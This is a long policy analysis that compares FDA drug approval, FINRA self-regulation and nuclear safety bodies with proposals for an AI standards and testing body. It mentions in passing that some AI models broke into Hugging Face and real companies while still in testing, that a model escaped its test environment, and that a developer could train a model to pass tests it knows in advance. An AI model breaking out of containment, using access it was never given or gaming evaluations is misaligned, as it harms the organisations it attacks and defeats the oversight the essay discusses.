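In the late 1990s the average drug application covered 5,303 people. Even if all of them took the drug, researchers would have about a 59 per cent chance of seeing no case of an injury that affects one person in 10,000. Trials of newer vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, have involved 70,000 participants. If half of them got the vaccine, the chance of seeing no case of such an injury falls to about 3 per cent.

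Monitoring therefore continues after a drug goes on sale. The FDA collects reports of bad reactions, searches patients' insurance claims for rare ones, and can add warnings or restrict a drug's use. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, count 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 of them, and manufacturers discontinued the rest.

Problems are more common when the FDA approves a drug on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether the drug helps patients live longer. It approved 52 new cancer drugs this way between 2011 and 2020. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of them later had a safety action, usually a new warning, although only two left the market for safety reasons.

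Proof of safety before sale depends on four conditions. The drug sold has to be the same as the one tested. The company has to name a use, so that reviewers can weigh a specific benefit against the risks. Researchers need an outcome they can measure, such as survival or infection. And the regulator needs a legal veto, or companies could sell the drug whatever the trials showed.

The importance of a defined use is clearest when the same product meets different needs. In 1999 Wyeth withdrew an earlier rotavirus vaccine from the American market because it could in rare cases cause a serious bowel obstruction. Few American children were at risk of dying from rotavirus, so even a rare complication seemed too great a risk. In poorer countries the virus killed far more children, and the same vaccine might have been well worth the risk. It became unavailable there too, although Danzon and Keuffel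 note that those countries had shown no interest in using it.

### Regulators and companies write the rules together

After thalidomide, other rich countries passed drug laws like the American ones, so a company that sold worldwide had to prove the same things to several regulators. The International Council for Harmonisation was founded in 1990 to reduce this duplication. Regulators and drug makers' associations from the United States, Europe and Japan use it to write common technical rules on the evidence a company needs for safety, effectiveness and manufacturing quality. The rules bind companies when governments adopt them.

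The council is the closest thing in medicine to a safety consortium. Rival firms take part through their associations, and according to Danzon and Keuffel they can now submit largely the same file to all three regulators. Each regulator still makes its own decision, and some requirements differ. The European agency often wants a new drug tested against the current treatment, while the FDA more often accepts a comparison with a placebo. Japan requires some trials on Japanese patients.

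Companies had an easy reason to join because they already needed a regulator's permission in each market, and common rules made that permission cheaper to get. No firm had to trust a competitor to hold back a product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a harder task with their planned standards body, because no law yet requires them to prove anything before release, and a stricter standard would add to their costs. The council's design also carries some risk of capture, since firms that help decide what counts as evidence will prefer evidence that is cheap to produce. Patients were not among the council's founders, although they were campaigning for seats in drug research at about the same time.

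### Did the 1962 law cost more than it saved?

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the rest of the decade if the law had not passed.

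Having fewer drugs could still be better for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing drugs that didn't work, so if the law had kept out useless drugs, sales of new drugs should have dropped off faster before 1962 than after. He found hardly any difference and concluded that the law had blocked good drugs along with bad ones. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

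Peltzman also checked this against the AMA's evaluations by counting every drug the AMA had expressed doubts about. Of 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62, 16 were either unproven or no better value than an alternative, compared with 9 of 94 for 1964–70. The share fell by about half, although the numbers were too small to rule out chance. He thought the money wasted on such drugs before 1962 was too little to justify the law. Companies had been selling all 16, which also shows how little a private evaluator could do about a drug it doubted.

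Peltzman's estimate has several weaknesses. New drug introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His model treats that fall as an ordinary slump and predicts a recovery that never came, but it rests on only 15 years of data. Danzon and Keuffel warn that he may have overstated the costs by attributing the whole decline to regulation, and understated the benefits. The tax figure sets the value of missing drugs against the money wasted on useless ones. It leaves out injuries that the law prevented, because he treated drug safety separately.

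Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to separate the law's effect from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, so something besides the law was evidently making drugs harder to discover in both countries. They estimated that the law had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 2.3. Danzon and Keuffel think the comparison may understate the law's effect, because British firms also wanted to sell in America and might have dropped drugs that couldn't win approval there.

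The law also delayed the drugs that were approved. The average time from a drug's first patent application to FDA approval rose from 3.5 years in the 1950s to 14 in the mid-1980s, and companies increasingly launched American discoveries in Europe first. Since the 1990s, the United States has no longer lagged behind Europe. The 1962 law probably reduced the number of new drugs a good deal, but that doesn't establish that patients were worse off. Danzon and Keuffel, who take these drawbacks seriously, still think the case for approval before sale is strong. Doctors now have far more drugs to keep track of, and insured patients have less reason to avoid buying ones that don't work.

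### Companies that pay their own reviewers

Part of the delay came from a shortage of FDA staff. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the agency to review their applications, and in return it commits to deadlines. By 2010 the fees covered 62 per cent of the cost of processing applications. The median review took 26.6 months before the act and 9.9 months after another law was passed in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

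An agency that depends on companies for most of its review budget might become reluctant to refuse them, but companies pay whatever the outcome, and Danzon and Keuffel point out that the FDA still rejects many applications. The deadlines may be a bigger problem. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to turn out unsafe. The FDA disputed his data, and he corrected them. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline left the market or received a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a label, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. Those percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so a few more corrections could change the ratio considerably.

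Comparisons of drugs approved before and after 1992 give a less clear answer. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 act were withdrawn or got a new boxed warning, up from 21.2 before it, but could not establish that the act was the cause. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in boxed warnings. Clark Nardinelli, one of those colleagues, was the FDA economist who wrote the agency's published reply to Carpenter.

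Patients may have gained overall from faster approval, even if it made drugs somewhat less safe. Danzon and Keuffel describe a 2004 study by Olson that found many more serious reactions to the drugs the FDA had reviewed fastest. Olson estimated that this harm offset only about 8 per cent of the years of life that patients gained from getting those drugs sooner. Demis Hassabis's proposal that industry pay for AI testing might involve a worse trade-off, because few people will die from having to wait for a new model. An AI testing body could accept industry funding without agreeing to the industry's deadlines.

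### What a general-purpose AI model could pass

Eguiluz and colleagues use thalidomide to argue that good regulation supports innovation in AI, as it has in medicine. They accept that drugs do physical harm while the harms from AI are "systemic". That difference makes parts of the drug sequence hard to copy for AI.

An AI product is easy to define at any one moment because the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, are a computer file, and every copy is identical. But people use those weights with safeguards, instructions and tools, and a developer can change any of these overnight. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running with some safeguards switched off. Approval would therefore have to cover a particular configuration and specify which changes need a new review.

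General-purpose models have no defined use, so reviewers have no single benefit to weigh against the risks. Customers use them to write software, ask about symptoms and occasionally plan crimes. The same answer to a DualChem chemistry question could help a student or a poisoner. A model sold only to read X-rays, however, could go through nearly the full sequence of steps required for a drug.

Reviewers could still measure particular dangers of a general-purpose model. In an uplift study, researchers might assign some volunteers to use the model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. This is close to a phase 3 trial, though it couldn't measure slow harms such as job losses.

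A good result would also be less reassuring for an AI model than for a drug. The formula for rare injuries works if trial participants resemble later patients and injuries occur at random. But attackers deliberately search for a jailbreak that works and then share it, so a weakness that appeared in none of 5,000 tests could be widely exploited a week after release.

Early trials also offer less protection for AI than for drugs. Most drugs can harm only those who take them, so a small trial puts few people at risk. In 2026, AI agents that developers were still testing broke into real companies, which had not agreed to take part. A developer would need to show that its test environment was sealed before starting anything like a phase 1 trial.

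Monitoring after release is easier for some models than for drugs. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can search its usage records and switch it off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, whereas the FDA had to trace Massengill's bottles one by one. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so no recall will retrieve them all.

Congress could let the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence refuse a release, as it let the FDA refuse a drug in 1938, because a legal veto doesn't depend on the technology. But the centre would struggle to review every frontier model at its present size, and the FDA's backlog before 1992 suggests that developers would soon complain about the wait.

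## Private rules under government supervision, from finance to AI

The US government's testing centre could oversee more models if a private body did most of the work and the industry paid for it. American finance has used this arrangement since the 1930s. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation, makes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, the US Treasury and finally three developers acting together used FINRA as their model for an AI body. Their plans differ most in how much power the government would keep.

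### How FINRA polices brokers

A firm that wants to trade shares for the American public generally has to join FINRA, a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. More than 3,200 firms belong, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists FINRA's work as writing and enforcing rules, licensing individual brokers, monitoring daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, and resolving disputes.

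FINRA's examiners also inspect firms' records. If they find a breach and the firm contests it, a hearing panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. Expulsion usually closes the business. A broker that resigns from FINRA can't keep dealing with the public, whereas a developer that dislikes the Frontier Model Forum's rules can resign and still sell its models.

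New FINRA rules generally need SEC approval, and the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing ones, as Thomas explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 from the industry.

### A predecessor that failed to police its members

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. Many brokers instead dealt directly with one another in the over-the-counter market. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these brokers form associations to discipline their own members, and the National Association of Securities Dealers registered with the SEC the following year. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, recounts this history in an August 2026 article for the Cato Institute. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted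 the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped the government would never have to use it.

In practice the government had to intervene fairly often. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over private regulators' rules and disciplinary decisions. Membership in the National Association of Securities Dealers became compulsory for brokers only in 1983.

The association's worst failure came in the 1990s. It owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who set prices there. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers hardly ever used odd eighths. Using only even eighths kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least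 $250, whereas competition might have cut the loss to $125.

In August 1996 the SEC reported that the association had failed to police its members. Dealers had followed the pricing convention for years, and some had pressured colleagues who broke it. The association had seen warning signs but had not investigated them properly, and dealers had too much influence over its work. The SEC censured the association, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The association also separated its regulatory arm from the market it owned. In 2007 it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA.

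Federal supervision hadn't prevented the failure, but it meant somebody had the power to correct it. The economists could expose the problem only because they had the dealers' quotes to study. If an AI body tested models privately and didn't publish the results, outsiders would have no similar data to check.

Some critics think FINRA is still too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

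### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026. Thomas had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and Google had adopted the structure in a June policy paper, but Hassabis's essay drew far more attention. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who usually opposes anything that resembles licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation.

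Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the body choose benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and set a threshold score. Any model that reached the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Weaker models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would raise the threshold as models improved. It would also encourage frontier developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, keep their systems secure and fund enough safety research.

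At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security. Developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass.

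Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass it before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Hassabis gave no date for the change and didn't define "effective". Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise timetable for making the system compulsory.

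Industry would provide most of the money, which would have to cover expert salaries and the computing power for large tests. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a majority and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

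He also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if the risks became serious enough. FINRA can punish a brokerage firm for breaking a rule, but it doesn't decide how fast the industry may develop. The essay doesn't specify who would call a slowdown or how many developers would have to agree. Competition law would also complicate any such agreement.

The timing of the review has two weaknesses. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model two days before release and still satisfy the wording. More importantly, the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a review shortly before release would have come too late. Thomas would also require models that a developer uses only internally to pass safety tests.

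### A federal agency or a supervised private body

About a month before Hassabis's essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Both men ultimately wanted binding rules, but they disagreed about whether the government should make the decisions itself or supervise a private body that made them.

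A Supreme Court ruling in June, *Trump v. Slaughter*, made that choice more important. The ruling lets the president dismiss the heads of almost every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, according to Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. A president could therefore press an AI agency to approve an ally's model or delay a critic's. Thomas sees this as a reason to prefer a private body, because the president couldn't remove its board. Gadinis is less reassured, because a federal official would still supervise the private body.

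The Treasury-backed draft came closer to Hassabis's plan, proposing an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the draft by mid-July. Claims Journal reported that the regulator's tests, its funding and the SEC's role were still undecided. Thomas points out that the SEC has unmatched experience of supervising private regulators but lacks the experts and security clearances to judge a model's abilities in hacking or biology. He would build a new supervisor around the testing staff of CAISI, the government centre that has since become CAISSI. By September, Gadinis was describing the Treasury's plan as one for a body that would report to a Treasury official.

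The plan then stalled. The White House drafted an executive order, but it didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had both spoken against new regulation. White House officials told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The government and the industry agreed on a voluntary testing framework in August, but it created no new regulator.

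### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three companies went ahead without government oversight. On 24 September The Information reported that they planned to call their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Nothing made public by early December shows that it has launched. The White House's accord with six developers, signed on 29 September, allows for such a body.

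The Authority would support outside testing before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices and set qualifications for the auditors who check them. The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted the Authority to supplement its work, but they hadn't settled how the two bodies would divide the testing.

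The candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser came from politics, business and AI research:

- Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026
- Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR
- Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board

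The group had not yet approached everybody on the list. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had contacted Krishnan about the top job. Barnes and Christiano, the candidates for scientific adviser, know the subject well, but both have ties that the Authority would need to manage. Barnes's organization, METR, evaluates the founders' models and might seek the Authority's approval as an auditor. Christiano's foundation is part of OpenAI.

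The developers hadn't said what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules. Without penalties or government backing, its main influence would come from certifying auditors, provided customers or insurers asked to see an audit. The founders would then be funding the body that certifies their own auditors.

| Plan | Who would run it | Who would supervise it | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
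| Hassabis's standards body | A board with an independent majority | The federal government | Yes, once review became compulsory |
| Amodei's agency | Federal officials | The White House | Yes |
| Treasury-backed draft | An independent regulator | The SEC, or in a later account a Treasury official | Undecided |
| Standards Authority | Leaders whom the three founders choose | Nobody | None announced |

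A private body could also make a public one less likely. fathomai warns in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules. In Segerson and Miceli's model, weaker support would make a law less likely, which would reduce the most that each developer would do voluntarily. If the Authority's existence alone satisfied legislators, the public could end up with less protection than before. But Congress might find it easier to pass a law if tested standards and qualified auditors already existed.

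### Tests that produce secrets

In July, after the Treasury plan became public, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), who have all worked on AI inside or alongside the government, set out five questions that the FINRA proposals left unresolved in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The questions concern independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

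A test of an AI model might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, whereas FINRA's examinations have never produced national security secrets. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with security clearance to help improve the tests without writing them. The body would publish ratings, give detailed findings to the developer and classify only the dangerous details. As long as officials didn't keep expanding what was classified, this would be more open than the nuclear industry's INPO, which keeps its grades from the public.

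A body's legitimacy depends partly on who has seats on it. Allied governments might not accept an American body funded by its own industry, and the public might not trust one that never considers jobs or privacy.

Testers also need access to the models. Developers currently grant it one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and could stop. Nguyen and colleagues propose a multi-year agreement covering both funding and access, including access to unreleased systems. A company then couldn't keep its membership, and the good reputation that comes with it, by paying its fees while refusing to let inspectors into its laboratory. Hiring staff will also be hard. Thomas thinks good engineers would cost about $1 million a year each, so CAISI's whole $10 million budget would pay for about ten.

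Measurement is the hardest of the five problems, because more money alone won't solve it. Models soon score near the maximum on many benchmarks, test results often omit their margin of error, and developers keep changing models after testing them. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's safety procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, and would describe early results as provisional.

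That advice is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's hope that compulsory testing could follow quickly. A regulator would struggle to justify banning a model over a score that it calls provisional. It could still require developers to submit to testing and publish the results from the start. Later, it could require models to pass the tests for dangers that testers can measure well.

### Keeping the board independent

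Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to leaving safety to the companies at all. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he calls for ways to ensure that laboratories make decisions in the public interest. ARI, an advocacy group, would let developers advise on the rules that bind them but not write them. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI says developers have retreated from several of their own safety commitments over the past year. Under its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a public regulator would set the standards and could never lower them. The government could also act in an emergency that the standards didn't cover, subject to quick court review.

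Thomas thinks a private body can resist capture if Congress designs the board carefully. Member firms would elect the industry governors together instead of each appointing one, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from each group. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, its government supervisor would write one. He also expects members to want strict enforcement against their rivals, because any rule costs some firms more than others.

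Nasdaq's dealers were rivals too, but they kept to a convention that suited them all. Three developers might likewise settle on a test that none of them expected to fail. Thomas's voting rule would also let the industry governors block independent candidates they disliked. The supervisor's power to write a missing rule is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the members' goodwill, though a president who opposed regulation could keep the supervisor from using it.

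To avoid control by industry or the president, Gadinis wants to copy the way international accounting standards are set. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write those standards, and for 25 years it was effectively a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the committee became a separate board whose full-time members gave up their outside jobs and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto over appointments to the board but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

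For AI, a similar board would write the standards and independent auditors would check whether each developer met them. Gadinis argues that the developers already have the necessary internal procedures. Microsoft, for instance, has put more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI through internal review since 2019. But outsiders cannot confirm that such reviews happened as described.

Accounting shows that a private board can become independent of its founders, but this took nearly thirty years and happened because the SEC had something the board wanted. No government has yet offered or refused the Standards Authority anything comparable. Companies also pay their own auditors. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a separate body to inspect auditors. AI auditors would probably need the same kind of supervision.

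### What a private body may lawfully decide

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which can't simply hand it to a private organisation. *Bill Walmsley v. FTC*, an appeals court case about horse racing's private regulator, sets out the usual rule, known as the private nondelegation doctrine. A private body may help regulate an industry if it remains subordinate to a government agency.

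FINRA had long seemed safe under that rule. Then Alpine Securities, a broker that FINRA was trying to expel through an expedited procedure, challenged FINRA's constitutionality. In July 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington granted Alpine an emergency injunction. *D.C. Circuit Grants Injunction in Constitutional Challenge to Private Regulator* (2024), in the Harvard Law Review, said the case could revive a doctrine that judges and scholars had treated as dead.

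In a fuller ruling in November 2024, the court held that FINRA may not expel Alpine until the SEC has reviewed the merits of the decision or Alpine's time to seek review has run out. FINRA could continue its hearing. The ruling was preliminary, so it did not decide whether FINRA's wider powers are constitutional.

The same reasoning could limit a private AI body. Blocking a model's release might cost the developer billions of dollars, and a few months' delay could do lasting damage because competitors release better models so quickly. A court might well insist that a federal agency review the refusal first. In Frazier's view, the private body would be unlawful with too little government control, but enough control to satisfy a court might make it as slow as the agency it was supposed to improve on.

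*Between Contract and Command* (2026) argues in partial reply that FINRA draws some of its authority from contracts with its members, so courts shouldn't treat it like a government agency. The argument would have been stronger before 1983, when a broker could still refuse to join. It fits the Standards Authority better, because three developers that bind themselves by contract aren't using government power. The nondelegation doctrine therefore shouldn't be an obstacle, but the contract also gives them no power over anyone who hasn't signed it.

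Frazier would let private bodies do research, write standards, test models and audit developers. A federal agency would decide whether to force a developer to hand over information, punish it or stop a release. Alternatively, a private body could make these decisions, but they would take effect only after a prompt independent review. Congress would set deadlines for the review and decide whether a developer could release the model with temporary safeguards in the meantime. He expects this to be faster than using one long procedure for every decision, because most decisions would never reach the agency.

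He would also set up several specialised bodies instead of a single FINRA for AI, each under an agency that knows its field. A cybersecurity body might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency and a biological one to the health department. CAISI would decide which models counted as frontier models and set minimum tests for all of them. This division would work best for a narrow product, such as a model that only designs proteins. A general-purpose model would have to go through several bodies at once. The incidents of 2026 are also hard to assign to one body, since a model that escapes its test environment is a problem for more than one sector. Frazier would leave such questions to CAISI, which might end up with some of the most difficult cases.

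Thomas accepts that the supervisor must approve every rule and be able to enforce the rules itself. His design conflicts with Frazier's on appointments. Thomas wants a board that the president can't dismiss, while Frazier expects a body with more coercive power to need leaders appointed by politically accountable officials. Congress may therefore have to choose between a board independent of the White House and one that can lawfully stop a release.

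Thomas suggests starting without a new law by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements between companies. The president could use it to set up a voluntary body with protection from antitrust liability. CAISI would approve the body's testing guidelines. Developers could refuse to follow them, but federal agencies would buy AI only from developers that followed them.

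### Who should pay for standards, testing and evaluation

Hassabis's plan to rely mostly on industry money is practical, because few other funders could match the salaries that developers pay. It also resembles how credit-rating agencies were funded before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage bonds that later failed.

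The number of payers also matters. FINRA could survive the loss of almost any one of its 3,200 members. Suppose the Standards Authority cost $150 million a year and its three founders split the bill equally. Each founder could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget, and would have leverage even without voicing the threat.

Thomas would reduce this leverage by having a law impose a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it, including people running foreign or open models on American machines. The law would set minimum and maximum rates to keep the body funded and limit its growth. Some of the largest sellers of computing power, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also develop AI, so much of the money would still come from familiar companies. But they couldn't withhold it, which removes most of the threat. The FDA's review fees protect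 it in a similar way.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that industry pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that maintains common AI benchmarks. No money from AI companies would go to deciding what "safe" means. They would assign the evaluations to organisations with a record of public service, and suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

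This is a sensible division, because a developer gains more from a weak standard than from a faulty testing tool, which its rivals would notice. Writing standards is the part that most needs neutral money, and it should also cost far less than running large tests. But Nguyen and colleagues don't say where that money would come from. Congress could provide it, but CAISI's budget suggests the amount might be small. Private donors could help, but many of those interested in AI safety made their fortunes in technology and may not be neutral.

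Standards committees can also write the rules. In June a committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute invited industry, government, academics and civil society to help write a risk framework for frontier AI (ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)). An open process gives developers less control over the result than a body they alone fund, but they can still afford to send more people to more meetings than a small charity can.

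Insurers and investors could help pay for audits because they stand to lose money if a model fails. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that insurers might require an audit before they cover an AI developer or a business that depends on its models, much as the nuclear industry's insurer relies on INPO. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, has donated to the institute, which Miles Brundage founded. Investors might also demand audits, particularly if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. Both groups would mainly care about losses they might bear. An insurer has little reason to pay for research on lost jobs, or on a catastrophe too large for any policy to cover.

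## Where the historical comparisons hold for AI and where they fail

People who want a safety consortium for AI often point to INPO, FINRA or aviation's Safety Team. Their argument has three premises:

- A certain body reduced harm in its industry.
- It succeeded because of certain conditions, such as a small number of firms.
- AI has the same conditions.

If all three are true, a similar body should reduce harm from AI. Simpson and colleagues use roughly this reasoning to turn eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power into five recommendations for AI consortia and two for national regulators.

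Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true. For example, an industry body may deserve little of the credit for safety improvements that followed its founding. American reactors became safer after utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules in the same years.

People can also be wrong about why a body succeeded. In a 2010 Claims Journal article, Michael Morris, the chairman of a large utility, called the involvement of chief executives "the key to the success of INPO". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives more weight to the regulator's power to revoke licences, and cites an argument that self-regulation lasts only under a constant threat of stricter rules. An AI developer's view of which explanation is right would determine whether it started by arranging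 meetings of chief executives or by seeking a strong regulator.

Finally, AI may lack the central authority that helped an earlier safety programme succeed. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. It then introduced a strict certification programme, and by 2010 it had lost no submarine certified under it. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Deepwater Horizon commission's report, cites this as evidence that dangerous industries can become safer. But the Navy owns all its submarines and can order its officers to comply, and nobody has that power over rival AI developers.

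Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of the three premises, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 51 per cent sure that all three are true. A consortium could still be a good idea, because it might work for reasons not found in any precedent.

### Five industries compared

Most of the disagreement is about whether AI has the right conditions. Seven of them probably matter most.

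| Condition | Nuclear power | Aviation | Medicines | Finance | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 US utilities in 2010 | Many airlines, few makers of large jets | Hundreds of drug makers | More than 3,200 US brokerage firms | About five to ten frontier developers |
| Are failures visible and traceable? | Meltdowns are; minor lapses rarely | Crashes are; near misses often need a report | Rare injuries can look like ordinary illness | Often only after someone studies the data | Often only after someone searches the logs |
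| Can anyone measure safety? | Partly, from shutdowns and radiation doses | Yes, from accidents per flight | Yes, for common effects, in trials | Partly, from losses and rule breaches | Only for some dangers |
| How fast does the product change? | Over decades | Over years | Hardly at all after approval | Products quickly, brokers' basic duties slowly | Over months, sometimes overnight |
| Does one firm's accident hurt all? | Yes, badly | Yes | Usually only the maker | In a banking crisis, yes; after one broker's fraud, less | Probably, if it is severe |
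| How closely do firms compete? | Little in 1979 | Closely on price, little on safety | Closely, but patents protect products | Closely | Very closely, often on release dates |
| Do states treat it as a strategic asset? | Yes, because of weapons | Yes, for military aircraft and manufacturing | Mainly in a pandemic | Yes for banks, hardly for brokers | Yes, especially the US and China |

AI most resembles nuclear power in its small number of firms. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, because training a frontier model takes enormous, visible data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrower than the one for nuclear equipment. Many of its steps depend on one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between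 6 and 59 manufacturers.

This concentration helps a government find out who is training a large model, but not whether the model is safe. It also may not last. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has already rivalled more expensive American models.

More developers would also mean more chances for someone to make a bad decision. Trout discusses this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, which exists even if every developer means well. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one and releasing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 14 per cent for three developers and 40 per cent for ten. A consortium could lower the risk by having developers check each other's judgement, although this would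 help less if they all relied on the same flawed test.

How much AI firms share a reputation may depend on the size of an accident. Trout, who works for the AI Underwriting Company, says insurers have begun to cover small and medium accidents, which helps customers tell careful developers from careless ones. But he warns that the public could turn against the whole industry after a catastrophe. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum might become the industry's equivalent of INPO but "has a very long way to go".

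AI differs most from the older industries in speed. A reactor runs for decades on much the same design, so what an inspector learns at one plant is useful at the next, and INPO can wait about two years between visits. A developer that released a model every three months would release eight between visits. Inspectors would do better to examine something that changes more slowly, such as how the developer decides whether a model is ready to release.

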